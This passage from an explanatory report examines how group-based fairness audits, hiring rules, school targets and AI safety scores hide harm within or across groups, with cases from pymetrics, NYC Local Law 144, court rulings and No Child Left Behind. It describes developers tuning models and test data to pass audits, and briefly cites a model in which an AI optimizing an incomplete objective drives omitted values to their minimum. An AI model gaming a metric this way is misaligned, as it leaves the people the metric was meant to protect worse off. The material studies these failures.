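Comparing only men and women would have revealed adverse impact on women in just 17 positions and on men in one. The intersectional results do not show a problem specific to Black women, and Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the racial disparities are similar for both sexes. Testing race and sex together would have made the 2020 audit stricter, but the auditors would still have been testing the bias group instead of the people who applied.

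### When the test becomes the objective

A court that compares selection rates is reviewing decisions an employer has already made. Raghavan and Kim argue that the same comparison works differently when a developer uses it to build a model. They write that, in practice, developers test a model, remove the inputs that contribute to a gap, retrain it and repeat until it passes. This may be an honest attempt to avoid discrimination, but it also protects the firm, because a plaintiff usually needs a statistical disparity to start a case.

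One concern is that developers stop asking why a gap exists and look only for a model that does not show it. Comparing selection rates does not measure accuracy, so a model that picks people at random passes. The result also depends on test data that the developer chooses. A firm whose model rejects too many people from one group can add better-qualified members of that group to the data. If the test counts only statistically significant gaps, the firm can use a smaller dataset. Both changes make the model look fairer without changing anything for applicants. A regulator could not easily prevent this by supplying neutral data, because different models need different kinds of data, such as results from a particular game or video interviews.

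Raghavan and Kim still see value in these tests. If managers have underrated Black employees for years, a fairness measure based on accuracy would treat those ratings as correct, while a comparison of selection rates doesn't use them. The tests also push firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps, and research suggests that such models often exist. Raghavan and Kim recommend also checking calibration and accuracy within each group. A developer can do this before deployment because the training data include outcomes, whereas an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

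The pymetrics case supports only part of this argument. The company did choose models by their results on a dataset it had assembled, and some of those models later failed with real applicants. But the auditors found no manipulation, and the company voluntarily gave outsiders the data that exposed the failures. It is also unclear whether searching for models that passed made anything worse, because models built with no fairness test might have had larger gaps, and nobody has compared the two on the same applicants.

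### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires annual audits of many automated hiring tools. Employers must publish impact ratios by sex, by race, and by combinations of the two, which goes further than the federal guidelines. But the law sets no minimum ratio, and a bad result does not oblige the employer to change anything.

Auditors can omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This affects intersectional groups most. If a racial group makes up 3% of applicants and is half women, its men and women each make up 1.5%, so the audit can omit the ratios for both. This avoids unreliable ratios in a small dataset, but in a vendor's dataset of a million applicants it could hide the results of 15,000 women.

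Auditors can also combine data from many jobs and employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's own worked example appears to do so. If the pymetrics records were combined this way, every group in the table above would pass the four-fifths rule, because the lowest selection rate, 51.9% for Asian women, is 89% of the highest. Reporting race and sex together does not reveal gaps in particular positions when the data are combined across positions.

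In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. The audits came from only 31 organizations and covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law applies to their software, so those without an audit in the sample did not necessarily break it.

Among the audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 80%. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. This is some evidence that the additional categories are useful, though it does not show how many of the gaps would not have appeared in separate comparisons by race and by sex. With more groups to compare, some low ratios will also arise by chance.

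The quality of the audits varied widely. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law allows when there are too few records. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random. As Raghavan and Kim's argument implies, random scores will normally pass a comparison of selection rates, whatever the real software does. For tools that score applicants, the law defines success as scoring above the median, although employers set their own cut-offs. An employer can also publish an audit with little or no data from its own hiring.

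Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. Under that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 80%. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios were below 80%.

### Enforcement and federal policy

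Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to enforce the law when they wrote. The department has since become more assertive. In a client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. The alert covers the department's work in general, so it is not evidence of a campaign on hiring audits.

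Federal policy, however, is moving away from disparate-impact liability, the principle that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its effects. A 2025 executive order called for less use of it. In July 2026 the Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule, and *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the department will now treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. *FTC pares back disparate impact* (Appel, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also cut back its use of disparate impact.

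Besides planning to repeal the 1978 guidelines, the EEOC voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It also voted to publish a proposal to stop collecting demographic data on large employers' workforces, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, dates that vote to July 21. Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories from the federal reports that gather this data, so the city might have to define its own if the reports end.

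Repealing the guidelines would remove the federal source of the four-fifths rule, but not disparate-impact law. The three-step test that courts use is in the civil rights statute, and private plaintiffs brought many of the cases that shaped it. New York City's law also has its own definition of the impact ratio. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex rules for employers in that state. Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) reports that a lawsuit against the software company Workday is testing whether applicants can bring discrimination claims against the vendor of a hiring tool. If they can, vendors like pymetrics would have to defend how their models treat real applicants, even if the federal guidelines are repealed.

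## Employers and schools held to group targets

Judges, managers and teachers had to work with group-based rules long before vendors such as pymetrics tuned software to a selection-rate rule. Their cases offer explanations that tests of software usually lack, because judges give reasons for ignoring a subgroup and teachers can describe how they chose whom to help.

### Black women at General Motors

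In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut the workforce at its St. Louis plant from 8,561 to 6,378. Its union agreement protected the longest-serving workers, so the company laid off people hired after May 24, 1968. Those laid off included every Black woman at the plant except one janitor, because the company had employed no other Black woman before 1970. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit noted in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977) that Black women made up nearly 22% of the population of metropolitan St. Louis. In late 1973 they held 155 of the plant's roughly 8,500 jobs.

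Five Black women sued General Motors on behalf of Black women, arguing that its seniority system prolonged the effects of past discrimination. In 1976 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri refused to hear the claim in that form, ruling that the women could allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". The court rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had employed women for years, although none of the women in the department that made car seats was Black. It thought the race claim belonged in another lawsuit against the company. When the judge in that lawsuit declined to merge the two, the court dismissed the race claim as well.

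The court worried about creating new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The number of combinations is a fair concern, since the statute's five grounds (race, color, religion, sex and national origin) can combine in 26 ways, each covering many actual groups. But plaintiffs name their group when they sue, so a court does not have to search through the combinations as an auditor does. A better reason for caution is that plaintiffs could define a group after seeing who lost out, which can make a chance pattern look like discrimination. That is hardly a worry when the group combines two listed traits and the employer laid off every Black woman on the production line.

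On appeal, the Eighth Circuit said it did not fully agree with this reasoning. It still upheld part of the judgment on other grounds, because two recent Supreme Court decisions had given seniority systems strong protection. No higher court therefore endorsed the refusal to combine claims.

### Two traits in one claim

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980). Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, had worked for a Texas nonprofit since 1967 and had applied for several promotions, all of which went to men or non-Black women. When the nonprofit advertised two vacancies in 1974, she discovered that it had already appointed a Black man to such a post on an acting basis. The trial court found no race discrimination, since the man was Black, and no sex discrimination, partly because women held 16 of the 36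 supervisory posts.

The appeals court held that neither fact could defeat a claim about Black women. Otherwise an employer could refuse to promote any Black woman and defend itself by pointing to the Black men and white women it had promoted, which is the pattern in Example 1.1. The statute lists its grounds with the word "or", which the judges read as covering any combination. They also relied on earlier cases about subsets of women, reasoning that if an employer may not single out mothers of young children, it may not single out Black women either.

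Judge Randall wrote the opinion but disagreed with her two colleagues on this point. She objected in a note that the earlier cases combined sex with a trait the statute does not list, such as having children. Those cases therefore could not settle how to treat evidence about white women and Black men in a claim that combines race and sex, which are both listed. She wanted the trial court to work through the consequences first. The appeals court sent Jefferies's combined claim back to the trial court without deciding whether she had suffered discrimination.

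In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal district court in Washington, D.C., accepted discrimination claims based on combined traits but, again worried about permutations, limited them to two traits. That limit would exclude a claim on behalf of Black Catholic women. Like an audit that checks at most two attributes at a time, it can miss harm that appears only when three are combined.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw analyzed these cases in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), the article that introduced the term "intersectionality". She argues that courts had defined sex discrimination by what happens to white women and race discrimination by what happens to Black men, so the law protects Black women only where their experience matches one of the two. She also expects their disadvantage to be more than the sum of racism and sexism. In statistical terms this is an interaction,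 and marginal tests can miss a gap when one is present.

Crenshaw points out that white men who allege reverse discrimination are also combining race and sex. If an employer treats white women and Black men well, white men cannot prove discrimination by race or sex alone. Yet she found no court that had rejected their claims for this reason. The white men in Example 1.1 would also have to combine race and sex to prove discrimination.

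A plaintiff who is allowed to bring a combined claim still has to prove it. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, another case Crenshaw discusses, the court would not let a Black woman represent all female employees, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. That left her with statistics on Black women alone. The number of Black women promoted to supervisor was only two below the expected level, and the court did not accept so small a shortfall as evidence of disparate impact.

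This is the same small-sample problem that leads regulators to keep their lists of groups short. But *Moore* also shows that the problem can be partly of a court's own making. Women held at most 6.6% of supervisory jobs at the company in the period the plaintiff complained about, and the disparity between Black and white men was smaller. A court could have weighed those figures alongside the sparse ones for Black women.

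### A balanced total with a discriminatory step

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a different way of hiding harm to members of a group. A state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor jobs to pass a written exam before it would consider them further. Four Black employees who had already done the job provisionally for almost two years failed the exam and sued. About a month before the trial, the state promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones.

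| | Candidates | Passed the exam | Promoted | Promoted, as a share of those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 48 | 26 (54%) | 11 (23%) | 42% |
| White | 259 | 206 (80%) | 35 (14%) | 17% |

The Black pass rate was 68% of the white rate, which fails the four-fifths rule. The state had apparently already lowered the pass mark to narrow this gap. If Black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 38 would have passed instead of 26. The state then favored the Black candidates who did pass, which raised the final ratio to 170%, and argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense.

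The Court disagreed by five votes to four. The relevant section of the statute forbids practices that would deprive "any individual of employment opportunities", so treating some Black employees well could not excuse an unjustified barrier for others. Justice Powell objected in dissent that a disparate-impact claim rests on group statistics, so it was odd to ignore the group's final result. The majority's reading has textual support, but the majority conceded that another part of the statute, taken alone, might favor looking only at the total.

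Under *Teal*, people who failed a test had a claim only if the exam itself had a disparate impact, and the state could still defend the exam by showing that it measured skills the job required. This is a practical answer to the objection that any set of rejected people can be called a group afterwards, because the court compares ordinary groups, but at each pass-fail step instead of only at the end. But if a step passes Black and white applicants at equal rates and excludes Black women, this comparison will not detect the harm unless the court also accepts claims that combine race and sex.

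### Facebook's protected categories

Facebook once wrote a rule under which adding a trait could remove a person's protection. *Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017), published by ProPublica, described the rule using leaked internal documents. On one training slide, moderators had to choose whether the company protected female drivers, Black children or white men from hate speech, and the correct answer was white men.

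Facebook deleted attacks on people based on traits from a list that included race, sex and religion. It protected a group defined by two traits only if both were on the list. "White men" qualified because race and sex were listed. "Black children" did not because age was not, so the company treated them as a "subset" of a protected category. By the same logic, Facebook left up a congressman's call to kill "radicalized" Muslims, while it removed an activist's post calling all white people racist and disabled her account for seven days.

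Whoever wrote the rule apparently had examples like female drivers in mind. A person familiar with the decision told Angwin and Grassegger that some subgroups did not seem especially sensitive and that the default was to allow speech. That judgment is reasonable for drivers, but the rule applied it to every unlisted trait. The rule also let anyone who wanted to insult a protected group do so simply by adding an adjective. The article does not show how often people did this on purpose.

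Facebook added age to the list after the story appeared. ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules* reported later in 2017 that poor children, beautiful women and Indian taxi drivers remained unprotected. It also found many decisions that did not follow the rules. Facebook admitted mistakes in 22 of the 49 cases that the reporters asked about, so changing the written rule would not necessarily change what users saw.

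The current policy, Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, is less rigid. It protects age, and gives "some protections" to unlisted traits such as occupation, when someone mentions them together with a listed trait. But the ban on the most severe attacks still has an exception for groups "representing less than half of a group", and the policy protects immigrants only against those attacks. The Intercept (2025) reported that under internal guidance from January 2025, when Meta loosened its rules, moderators were to remove a post calling Hispanics dirty but allow one calling Mexican immigrants trash. Adding a word that narrows the group can therefore still reduce its protection.

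### How No Child Left Behind counted pupils

The best evidence on how people respond to group targets comes from schools, because officials test millions of pupils and keep the scores. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required states to set absolute targets for school performance and hold schools to them (Gamoran 2013, *Educational Inequality in the Wake of No Child Left Behind*). The final target was for all children to be proficient by 2014 (Regenstein, Boer and Zavitkovsky 2018, *Establishing Achievable Goals*).

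Each state chose its own tests and pass mark. A school had to reach the year's target pass rate in reading and in mathematics, overall and for each listed group: the major racial and ethnic groups, pupils from low-income families, pupils with disabilities and pupils still learning English. If one group missed the target in one subject, the whole school usually failed, and repeated failure brought penalties. A group counted only if the school had enough pupils in it, and each state set that minimum.

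The law did not set separate targets for intersections such as Black pupils with disabilities, or for pupils with very low scores, who can be found in every listed group. Bellwether's *The Impact of Standards-Based Accountability* (2020) describes the aim of such systems as helping all students meet high standards, whatever their background. Given that aim, a school that met the target by ignoring its weakest pupils was gaming the specification.

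Suppose a school has 50 Black pupils and must get 60% of them past a mark of 50 points. Currently, 28 pass, 4 score 48, and the other 18 score around 25. The school can meet or avoid the target in several ways.

| What changes | Pass rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 of 50 (56%) | Misses the target |
| The 18 weakest pupils each gain 20 points | 28 of 50 (56%) | Misses the target |
| Two pupils go from 48 to 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) | Meets the target |
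| Four pupils who fail become exempt | 28 of 46 (61%) | Meets the target |
| The state raises the minimum group size from 40 to 60 | Not counted | No target for this group |

The last three rows show the three ways a group target can go wrong: neglecting people within a group, moving people between groups, and changing which groups count. Evidence that one of these happens is not evidence that the others do.

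### Neglect within a group

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested whether Chicago schools neglected some pupils. They compared fifth graders who took the state test in 2002, after No Child Left Behind had attached consequences to it, with fifth graders who took it a year earlier. They used the children's third-grade scores to compare pupils who had started at similar levels. They also studied a similar reform the school district introduced in 1996.

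After both reforms, reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among the weakest, and results for the strongest were mixed. The pass mark differed between programs, grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers shifted their attention toward pupils near it. This variation makes the explanation more convincing, since gains from a general improvement in teaching would not be expected to follow the pass mark. But Neal and Schanzenbach used test scores to infer how teachers spent their time and did not observe it directly.

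Jennifer Booher-Jennings saw teachers at one Texas elementary school classify pupils as safe, worth helping or hopeless, then concentrate on the "bubble kids" near the pass mark (*Below the Bubble*, 2005). The teachers also gave priority to pupils who had enrolled early enough in the year for their scores to count. Her fieldwork covered only one school, so it cannot show how common this was, though similar accounts appeared elsewhere. In slides on their Chicago study, Neal and Schanzenbach quote a press report in which teachers say they were told to "cross off the kids who would never pass" and those who were certain to pass.

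Other studies did not find the same pattern. *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?* (Ballou and Springer, 2017) compared mathematics scores in a grade before and after that grade's results began to count, which was possible because states phased in the law grade by grade. It generally found no evidence that gains were concentrated near the pass mark.

In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) compared states that already had similar accountability systems with states that had none before the law. They used a national test with no consequences for schools, so teaching to the state test is less of a concern. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, with gains among both low and high scorers. It had no detectable effect on fourth-grade reading. The comparison assumes that nothing else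 affected the two sets of states differently after 2002.

These findings can all be true, because low scorers nationwide may have gained from more mathematics teaching even where a district gave most of its extra attention to other pupils. The Chicago study is good causal evidence that a pass-rate target can leave the weakest pupils without the gains that others receive. It does not show that the target lowered their scores, and the later studies are good reason not to expect the same result everywhere.

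The subgroup targets themselves may also have helped. Douglas Lauen and Michael Gaddis (2012), in *Shining a Light or Fumbling in the Dark?*, followed pupils in North Carolina and found that pressure on a school over a particular group raised test scores, more in mathematics than in reading. But Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger (2003), who studied earlier state rules in *Unintended Consequences of Racial Subgroup Rules*, found that minority pupils improved no faster in schools where their group was large enough to have its own target than in schools where it was too small.

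Kane and Staiger also warned that subgroup targets penalize diverse schools, which have more targets to meet and so more chances to miss one through bad luck. If a school has a 95% chance of meeting each target and the results are independent, its chance of meeting all its targets in two subjects is about 90% with one group (two targets) and 60% with five groups (ten targets). Overlap between the groups would raise the second figure somewhat.

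### Moving people between groups

A school can also raise its pass rate without improving its teaching, by changing whose scores count. The clearest evidence comes from state systems before No Child Left Behind, when schools could often leave pupils with disabilities out of their results.

In *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002), David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler followed individual pupils in Florida before and after the state introduced a high-stakes test. After the test was introduced, schools became significantly more likely to reclassify low-income and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled. Schools with many poor pupils did this most. Because the researchers compared the same children over time, changes in enrollment cannot easily explain the result. Some of the new diagnoses may have been correct, and some pupils may have received useful help as a result.

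Julie Cullen and Randall Reback (2006) tested more directly whether schools acted strategically in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*. Texas rated schools partly on the pass rates of separate racial groups and of poor pupils. If Hispanic pupils were the only group holding a school back, exempting a weak Hispanic pupil would help its rating more than exempting a weak white one. Cullen and Reback compared changes in exemption rates between groups in the same school, and between schools with different incentives, and found a moderate amount of strategic behavior. Together, this study and the Florida one are strong causal evidence that schools moved some pupils to improve their ratings.

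No Child Left Behind made it less useful for schools to reclassify low-scoring pupils as disabled. It required schools to test at least 95% of each group and listed pupils with disabilities as one of those groups. A Black pupil reclassified as disabled still counted as Black, so reclassification no longer removed a low score from the racial group's pass rate. Overlapping groups can therefore make a target harder to game, but they do not create a target for the overlap itself, such as Black pupils with disabilities.

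Movement between groups can also distort a pass rate when no one is gaming it. Suppose 30 of a school's 100 English learners pass the reading test. The school then decides that 20 of those 30 no longer need language support, and they leave the group. The group's pass rate drops from 30% to 12.5% (10 out of 80), although no child reads worse. Federal officials later let states keep counting former English learners in the group for two years, which would restore the rate to 30% in this example.

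### Changing which groups count

States could change the results without any school changing what it did. In 2006 the Associated Press calculated that schools were leaving the scores of about 1.9 million pupils, or one in 14, out of the law's racial categories because their groups were too small. Minority pupils were much more likely than white pupils to be left out. These children still counted toward their school's overall pass rate, and often toward another group's, such as that of low-income pupils, but the law did not hold the school accountable for the results of their racial group.

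Some minimum size is necessary, because pass rates in tiny groups are unreliable and publishing them could reveal individual scores. States also had another motive for setting a minimum, because a higher one meant that fewer schools would fail. *Fifty Ways to Leave a Child Behind* (Davidson, Reback and colleagues, 2015) found that in the law's early years the share of schools missing their targets ranged from less than 1% in one state to more than 80% in another. Much of the variation came from how the states' technical choices interacted with one another and with school features such as size and ethnic diversity.

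A group below the minimum size cannot cause a school to fail, but the effect of this exclusion on children is not established. To measure it, researchers would need to compare similar pupils in groups just above and just below the minimum, or before and after a state changed it. The comparison by Kane and Staiger comes close, and it suggests that pupils whose groups did not count lost little.

### What the 2015 law changed

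The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, dropped the 2014 deadline and let states set their own goals. A school no longer fails automatically because one group misses one target. States must instead identify at least the lowest-performing 5% of the schools that receive federal funds for poor pupils, as well as schools where any listed group is consistently underperforming.

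Pass rates remain part of every state's system, but states can also give schools credit for pupils' growth. In the example with 50 Black pupils, a growth measure would reward the school for raising the scores of its 18 weakest pupils by 20 points each. How much this reduces the incentive to concentrate on pupils near the pass mark depends on the weight a state gives to growth.

States still choose the minimum group size but must use the same number for every group. The act also requires them to publish test results that people can cross-tabulate by race, sex, disability and English proficiency. A parent can therefore look up the results of Black girls with disabilities if the group is large enough to protect privacy, but federal law does not require a state to act on those results.

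## Objectives defined over other partitions

Fairness constraints, hiring rules and school targets all score a system by its averages over chosen groups. Many objectives outside discrimination law do the same. A hospital may track a program's errors by disease, and a developer may rate a chatbot's safety by language or type of harm. Results within a category can then change a great deal without changing the score, as long as the category's average stays the same.

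### What averages leave out

An objective that depends only on the average result in each cell of a partition is unaffected by changes within a cell that cancel out. For example, if a translation program is scored by language, and it gets better at formal French and worse at French slang by the same total amount, its French average stays the same. So does any score based on the language averages, such as the overall average, the gap between the best and worst languages, or the result for the worst language.

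A standard identity in statistics separates what such an objective covers from what it leaves out:

total variance = variance between cell averages + average variance within cells

A developer who closes every gap between cells reduces the variance between cells to zero, but the variance within them can still be large. For yes-or-no outcomes, these variances should be calculated from underlying rates, such as how often a chatbot fails on each kind of prompt. The total variance of the raw outcomes depends only on the overall rate, so closing a gap between cells without changing that rate would raise the variance within them.

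Suppose a company tests a chatbot on eight equally common kinds of prompt, with these true failure rates. The numbers are invented.

| | Medicine, short | Medicine, long | Law, short | Law, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 8% | 10% | 18% |
| French | 2% | 26% | 6% | 6% |

The chatbot fails on 10% of prompts in each language, so comparing languages shows no problem. A finer partition reveals more, but if the company has only 800 test prompts, it also makes each cell's failure rate less certain. The variances below are in squared percentage points.

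| Partition | Variance between cells | Variance within cells | Prompts per cell | Standard error at a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 | 57 | 400 | 1.5 points |
| Language and topic | 16 | 41 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| Language, topic and length | 57 | 0 | 100 | 3.0 points |

If the company then divided the prompts into 80 cells, each would have ten. Chance alone would add about 84 to the variance between the measured rates, more than all the real variation. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) addresses this with a training method that penalizes a subgroup's gap mainly when it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. With ten prompts per cell, that threshold is more than 18 points, so a real gap of 15 points would often bring almost no penalty.

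In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (2018), Speicher, Heidari and colleagues apply the same split to unfairness. They give each person a benefit of 1 for a correct decision, 2 for an undeserved favorable one and 0 for an undeserved unfavorable one, then measure how unequal the benefits are. Their index, half the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, is exactly the sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them. *Understanding Classical Decomposability of Inequality Measures* (2026) explains that some familiar measures, including the Gini coefficient, do not split this way.

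Speicher and colleagues prove that crossing one partition with another, such as race with sex, never lowers the between-group part of unfairness. For a logistic regression on data about criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, that part still peaked at only about 0.01 across groups defined by race and sex, while overall unfairness peaked near 0.6. Much of the rest, though, is ordinary prediction error rather than hidden discrimination.

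### When leaving a group out harms it

Leaving a group out of an objective is likely to harm that group when it competes with the groups the objective includes for something limited, such as a teacher's time or a model's capacity. The omission does not by itself cause harm.

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over everyone. Suppose there are only two groups, and a developer takes the model with the lowest average error and retrains it for group A alone, reducing the error there. The error in group B must rise, because otherwise the new model would have a lower average error than the original. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove a weaker version for any number of groups. For at least one group, omitting it from worst-group training either leaves the ordinary model optimal or allows a solution that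 performs worse on that group. They stress that this does not mean every omitted group is harmed.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models the world as a set of attributes that people value and that compete for resources. In this model, if an agent's objective includes only some attributes and the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could raise its score by diverting resources from that attribute.

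The theorem fits a school that can move teaching time away from pupils whose results the objective doesn't count. It fits an image classifier less well, because getting better at recognizing one kind of image need not make the classifier worse at recognizing another. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model and finds conditions for catastrophic outcomes even when the objective includes every attribute that people care about.

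### Training for the worst group

A developer who knows which groups are at risk can train a model to do well on the worst-performing group instead of on average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on three datasets in which a clue usually predicts the right answer but sometimes misleads. In Waterbirds, which they built by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the model predicts hair color, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and words like "never" usually signal a contradiction.

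They formed each group, such as waterbirds on land, by combining the clue with the correct answer. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's error is high, so training focuses on the worst-performing group. The table shows accuracy on test data.

| | Smallest group in the training data | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, worst-group training | Overall, ordinary training | Overall, worst-group training |
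|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

These gains depended on strong regularization, which stops a model from fitting its training data perfectly. Without it, worst-group training on CelebA gave 100% accuracy in every group on the training data but only 41.1% in the worst group on test data, the same as ordinary training. The objective covered every relevant group and the model satisfied it completely, but too little of what the model learned about the rare group carried over to new cases. Sagawa and colleagues partly corrected for this by adding a penalty proportional to 1/√n for a group with n examples. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

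Protecting the worst group can also raise overall error. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyzes a simple case with two features, one reliable and one that points to the wrong class for a minority. Suppose the misleading feature is twice as strong as the reliable one, and the minority is 5% of cases. A linear classifier tuned to the majority errs on about 1% of the majority and 91% of the minority, or 6% overall. Discarding the misleading feature minimizes the worst group's error, but the classifier then errs on 16% of both groups.

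An objective that protects a group can still leave some people within it unprotected. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of the Waterbirds dataset. Most existing methods then did notably worse on their worst group, and the accuracy of one method that had done very well on the original data fell by about 34.7%. The groups stayed the same, but the developers had optimized for an average over the original mix of species.

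### Hidden groups in medical images

In medicine, the missing categories are often kinds of disease. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognized subsets of cases within a label.

Their most worrying example is a classifier trained to detect pneumothorax (collapsed lung) on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so its presence shows that a doctor has already found the problem.

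The researchers labeled the test images for drains and calculated the AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. About 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already in treatment. The classifier was worst at finding patients with an untreated pneumothorax, which can be fatal.

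A hip-fracture classifier showed a smaller gap. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of 81 cervical fractures and 90.0% of 38 subtle ones. It missed about four of the subtle fractures. The difference was statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label subtypes in advance, but may leave out an important one. A reviewer can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook rare ones. An algorithm can cluster images that the model represents similarly, then compare error rates between clusters. In the chest X-rays, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. Clustering barely separated the known subtypes in a dataset of bone X-rays.

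### Searching for weak slices

Researchers now call this kind of search "slice finding" or "slice discovery". According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods searched recorded attributes, while later ones clustered cases by a model's internal representations. The later methods do not need a recorded attribute, but they may return a cluster that nobody can interpret. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) therefore requires a useful slice to have both a large performance gap and a coherent meaning. It finds meaningful slices in synthetic and real medical images, and reports that developers can use them to reduce the gaps.

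Searching many slices carries the same risk of false alarms as auditing many groups, so *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) argues that researchers should propose and validate slices in separate steps. A genuine slice may also be too broad. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of blond men in CelebA, among whom young men and men with rosy cheeks may be distinct sources of error.

Another approach improves a model without group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues start with an ordinary model and collect held-out cases where it assigns a low probability to the correct answer. They find a few directions in the model's internal representation along which those cases vary most, and learn a correction restricted to those directions. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 90.1% on Waterbirds and from 72.1% to 78.2% on hospital records, where the groups combined race and sex. The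 method cannot help if the model's representation lacks the information needed to get those cases right.

Training for listed groups can help unlisted ones even when a developer knows only one relevant attribute. On chest X-rays, worst-group training by race alone raised accuracy for the worst-performing combination of race and sex from 41.7% to 69.6%. This may be because the same misleading clue causes errors in both listed and unlisted groups.

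Results were very different on a registry of heart patients. When the researchers tuned a method called Learning from Failure using age groups alone, its accuracy was 39.7% in the combination of age and sex where it did worst, compared with 91.3% when they used no group information. But overall accuracy also fell, to 68.9%, so accuracy must have been low in at least one age group. That points to a tuning failure more than to harm hidden inside the age groups.

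These results are more convincing when the groups used for evaluation were not used in training. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) learns its own groups and evaluates performance on different ones.

### Safety scores for language models

Developers and testers often summarize a language model's safety as an average over types of harm. If a model responds safely to 90% of prompts in each of nine categories and 30% in a tenth, its average is 84%.

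*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models gave safe responses 73.2% of the time on average across ten categories. The six best all scored above 83%, but none of them gave safe responses most of the time on privacy and impersonation. The models are now old, but any model can score high on average and still score low in particular categories.

Averages can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) measured stereotypes in six models across four languages. The overall scores for Spanish and German differed by only 0.004, but Spanish scored 0.025 higher on gender, while German scored 0.018 higher on race and 0.020 higher on religion.

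*WinoQueer-NL* (2026) reports an extreme case from a test of Dutch-language models, in which a score of 50% means no preference for or against stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. The weighted average was 50.5%, but scores reached 88.1% for sentences about transgender people and fell to 19.3% for sentences about queer people. A developer who aimed only for an average of 50% would have nearly met that target with these biases still in place.

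Language is a common source of weak cells. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested how models respond to children and found that some models that were acceptable in English did much worse in Urdu on nearly every kind of question. Results in Mandarin were often close to those in English.

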